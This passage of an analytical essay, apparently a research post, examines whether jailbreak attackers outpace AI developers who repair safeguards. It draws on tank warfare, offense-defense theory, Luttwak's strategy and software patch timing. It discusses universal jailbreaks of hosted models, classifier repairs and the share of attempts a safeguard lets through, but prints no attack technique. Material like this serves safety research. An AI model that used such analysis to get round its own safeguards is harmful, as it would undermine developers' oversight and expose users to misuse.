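Fable 5's 19 days offline reflect a government order more than the time the repair took. Claim (b) requires measuring from when one side's measure is in use to when the other side's answer is in use, which gives two gaps for Fable 5. At most two days passed between the public launch and the jailbreak, and 20 days passed between officials hearing of the jailbreak and the new classifier going live. The attackers were faster than the defender here, whereas the defender was faster in the raw tank dates. Neither result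 deserves much weight, because Amazon's researchers were testing the safeguards rather than trying to misuse the model, the 20 days include the negotiations with the government, and the Mark IV was already in production before Bullecourt.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Three gaps are too few to show a trend, so a theory of how such contests develop might be a better guide. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that as both sides spend more, the extra spending often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

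One of their examples is the search for software flaws. A system has N flaws. The attacker's effort, A, and the defender's, D, are both measured in flaws found. The two sides search independently, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can then expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender missed. The results below are for a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides.

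| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender missed | Usable flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that it has already fixed most of the ones the attacker finds.

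If jailbreaks behaved in this way, a developer that kept searching and repairing would eventually leave attackers with no working jailbreaks. How soon depends on how many jailbreaks exist. With 1,000 possible jailbreaks, the attacker's number of working jailbreaks would keep growing until each side had found 500. UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after every round of repairs, which suggests that many more remained. People can phrase a request in practically endless ways. A new model may also bring new weaknesses, but the formula assumes that no new flaws appear during the search.

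Garfinkel and Dafoe describe conditions that together are enough to produce the shift towards defence. The two that matter most for safeguards are that full protection at any one point stops an attack there, and that the defender can protect every point with enough investment. Tank armour did not meet the first condition, because no plate a tank could carry would stop a field gun's shell. AI safeguards come closer to meeting it, since Fable 5's new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but their developers may be unable to protect every point, however much they invest.

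Missile defence is an example of a contest that probably never turns in the defender's favour. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. A safeguard that stops a fixed share of attempts has the same weakness. If it stops 85%, it lets through 15 of 100 attempts and 150 of 1,000, even if the developer's capacity to check them also grows tenfold. Closing attackers' accounts could change this by limiting how many attempts each attacker can make.

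Automation could help either side. In the software model, better search tools have the same effect as more effort, so they may favour attackers for some time. But if a developer and its attackers search for jailbreaks with similar AI systems, they may find the same ones, so the developer would already have blocked more of what the attackers find. Developers could measure how often two such searches find the same jailbreak.

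The theory is little help in predicting pace because it treats a conflict as a single round in which both sides invest everything at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they did not explore this in depth. Their model could therefore be right about which side eventually gains from more investment without showing how many months each side will take to respond to the other.

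### Success that provokes a countermeasure

The strategist Edward Luttwak (2002) argues in *Strategy*, a talk about his book of that name, that a business with a good product can keep expanding, but an army that keeps winning in the same way will eventually fail because others respond to its victories. He calls the turning point the culminating point of success. One of his examples is a "really magical antitank weapon" that no countermeasure could defeat. Armies would respond by no longer using tanks, which would leave the weapon with nothing to destroy.

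The theory implies that a striking new device gives only a brief advantage. *The Logic of War and Peace* (Hood, 2020), a review of the book, adds that less remarkable equipment stays useful for longer because opponents make less effort to counter it. The German field gun, an ordinary weapon, fits this well. It could destroy a tank on the first day tanks fought and was still the main defence against them in the autumn of 1918, whereas the K bullet was much less reliable once the Mark IV arrived.

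The Mark IV fits Luttwak's theory less well, since its thicker plate was not a reaction to the K bullet's success at Bullecourt. After the German army's successes against tanks, its high command also became less interested in anti-tank defence, the opposite of what the theory might suggest. Luttwak could reply that victory makes the winner overconfident, as he also says in the talk. But if success can lead to either effort or neglect, the theory cannot predict when the next countermeasure will come.

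Applied to AI, Luttwak's theory predicts that the best-known safeguards will attract the most attackers and that developers will repair the most widely used jailbreaks fastest. It also suggests that a safeguard can go too far. If Anthropic kept widening Fable 5's safety margin, for example, the classifier could eventually hinder the people who fix software flaws so much that it harmed security more than it helped. The theory offers no way to calculate the margin at which this would happen.

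Hood also reports Luttwak's warning about uniform equipment. Armies save money by buying many copies of one advanced system, but every copy has the same weaknesses. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes Luttwak's advice to develop "diverse second-best equipment" alongside the best. A hosted model is an extreme case of uniformity, since a universal jailbreak that works for one user will probably work for the rest. But a central fix also reaches every user, so the warning is more worrying for open-weight models, where a shared weakness stays in every copy.

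Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, rejects the idea that war has a paradoxical logic of its own, arguing that its apparent paradoxes disappear on closer analysis. He criticises one popular example of such a paradox, the belief that American strength in conventional war pushes enemies into irregular warfare. In his view, this wrongly treats many different enemies as one group. Most of those who use irregular methods did so before American superiority became obvious, and changing methods is hard for them too.

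His objection applies at least as well to jailbreaks. The people who attempt them include paid testers, hobbyists, criminals and perhaps governments, and a fix that stops one group's method may not affect another's. Someone who already uses an open-weight model is not reacting to the hosted model's safeguards. The German army was more unified because it had a single high command, but even there someone ordered the anti-tank rifle while the generals were dismissing the tank.

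### Software flaws and slow installation

Ordinary software may be a closer match to AI than either war. Attackers look for flaws, and the maker writes a patch and sends it out over the internet. Large organisations have also recorded the timing of these steps for years.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports figures from Google's threat researchers showing that the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks begin before the patch is out, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* describes as routine. This is much better evidence of attackers speeding up than anything in the tank record, but a progress curve cannot describe it, because the formula never falls below zero. The figures also don't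 settle Clauset's objection, since the attackers may have become faster or there may simply be more of them.

Defenders have been getting slower at patching flaws. According to CyberScoop's report on Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited, down from 38%. Since about three-quarters of these flaws remained at least partly open, the 43-day median probably covers only flaws that were fully fixed, so the typical delay is probably longer.

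The amount of work explains part of this. According to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than in the previous year. Some programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws have closed because they could not handle the backlog. A developer that invites jailbreak reports could have the same trouble if AI tools make jailbreaks easy to find, because someone must reproduce each one before deciding whether to fix it.

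The software record suggests that attackers will often be using a jailbreak before the developer has a repair, and that repairs will fall behind if reports arrive faster than staff can assess them. Its other main lesson, that users are slow to install repairs, does not apply to hosted models, where users have nothing to install. For open-weight models, the software record understates the problem, because most companies that delay a patch still want their systems to be secure, while people who misuse a model do not want the repair.

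Retraining a classifier is also a different kind of repair from patching software. A patch can often remove a flaw completely, and testers can check that the old attack no longer works. Retraining changes which requests the system blocks, so close variants of an attack may still get through and some harmless requests may be blocked. However, attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, as happened with the Firefox fixes, while a classifier on a private server reveals only which requests it refuses.

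### Records that would allow a fair test

A fair test of claim (b) needs a dated history of many jailbreaks and repairs. For each one, the record would have to include:

- the day the safeguard went into use;
- the day someone first got past it, and the day the developer found out;
- the day the repair reached users, with any delay due to a government order listed separately;
- the working hours on each side and the number of people trying;
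- whether the attack pierced the safeguard or went round it.

Attackers may find jailbreaks faster because they have learned or because there are more of them, and telling which requires knowing how many people are looking. If four times as many people are looking and jailbreaks appear twice as fast, the attackers have not necessarily become more skilful.

The record must also include attempts that failed. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined repeated attempts to win research grants, build successful companies and carry out deadly terrorist attacks. For those who eventually succeeded, the time between failures shrank roughly as a learning curve predicts. For those who never did, it showed no significant trend, although both groups failed a similar number of times. Anyone who collected only successful jailbreaks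 might therefore find a learning curve that most attackers do not follow.

Some safeguards will still be unbroken when the study ends, and some jailbreaks unrepaired. Leaving them out would make both sides look faster than they are, which is the likely problem with the 43-day median for software. A survival curve avoids this bias by including unfinished cases when it shows what share remains open after each number of days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses one to analyse more than a billion anonymised repair records. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company with an interest in the subject, but the method suits jailbreaks just as well.

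Far fewer than a billion records would be enough. If the gaps between jailbreaks were as scattered as the three wartime gaps, about 75 gaps from one side would give a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a b of 0.5 from zero. This figure is rough because three gaps are a poor guide to both scatter and trend. For comparison, *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) calculated b for American drone strikes over moving windows of 50 attacks. Developers are best placed to collect such a series, since they know when each safeguard changed and can see many of the failed attempts in their logs. OpenAI and UK AISI could start with the dates and working hours for each round of attack and repair on GPT-5.6.
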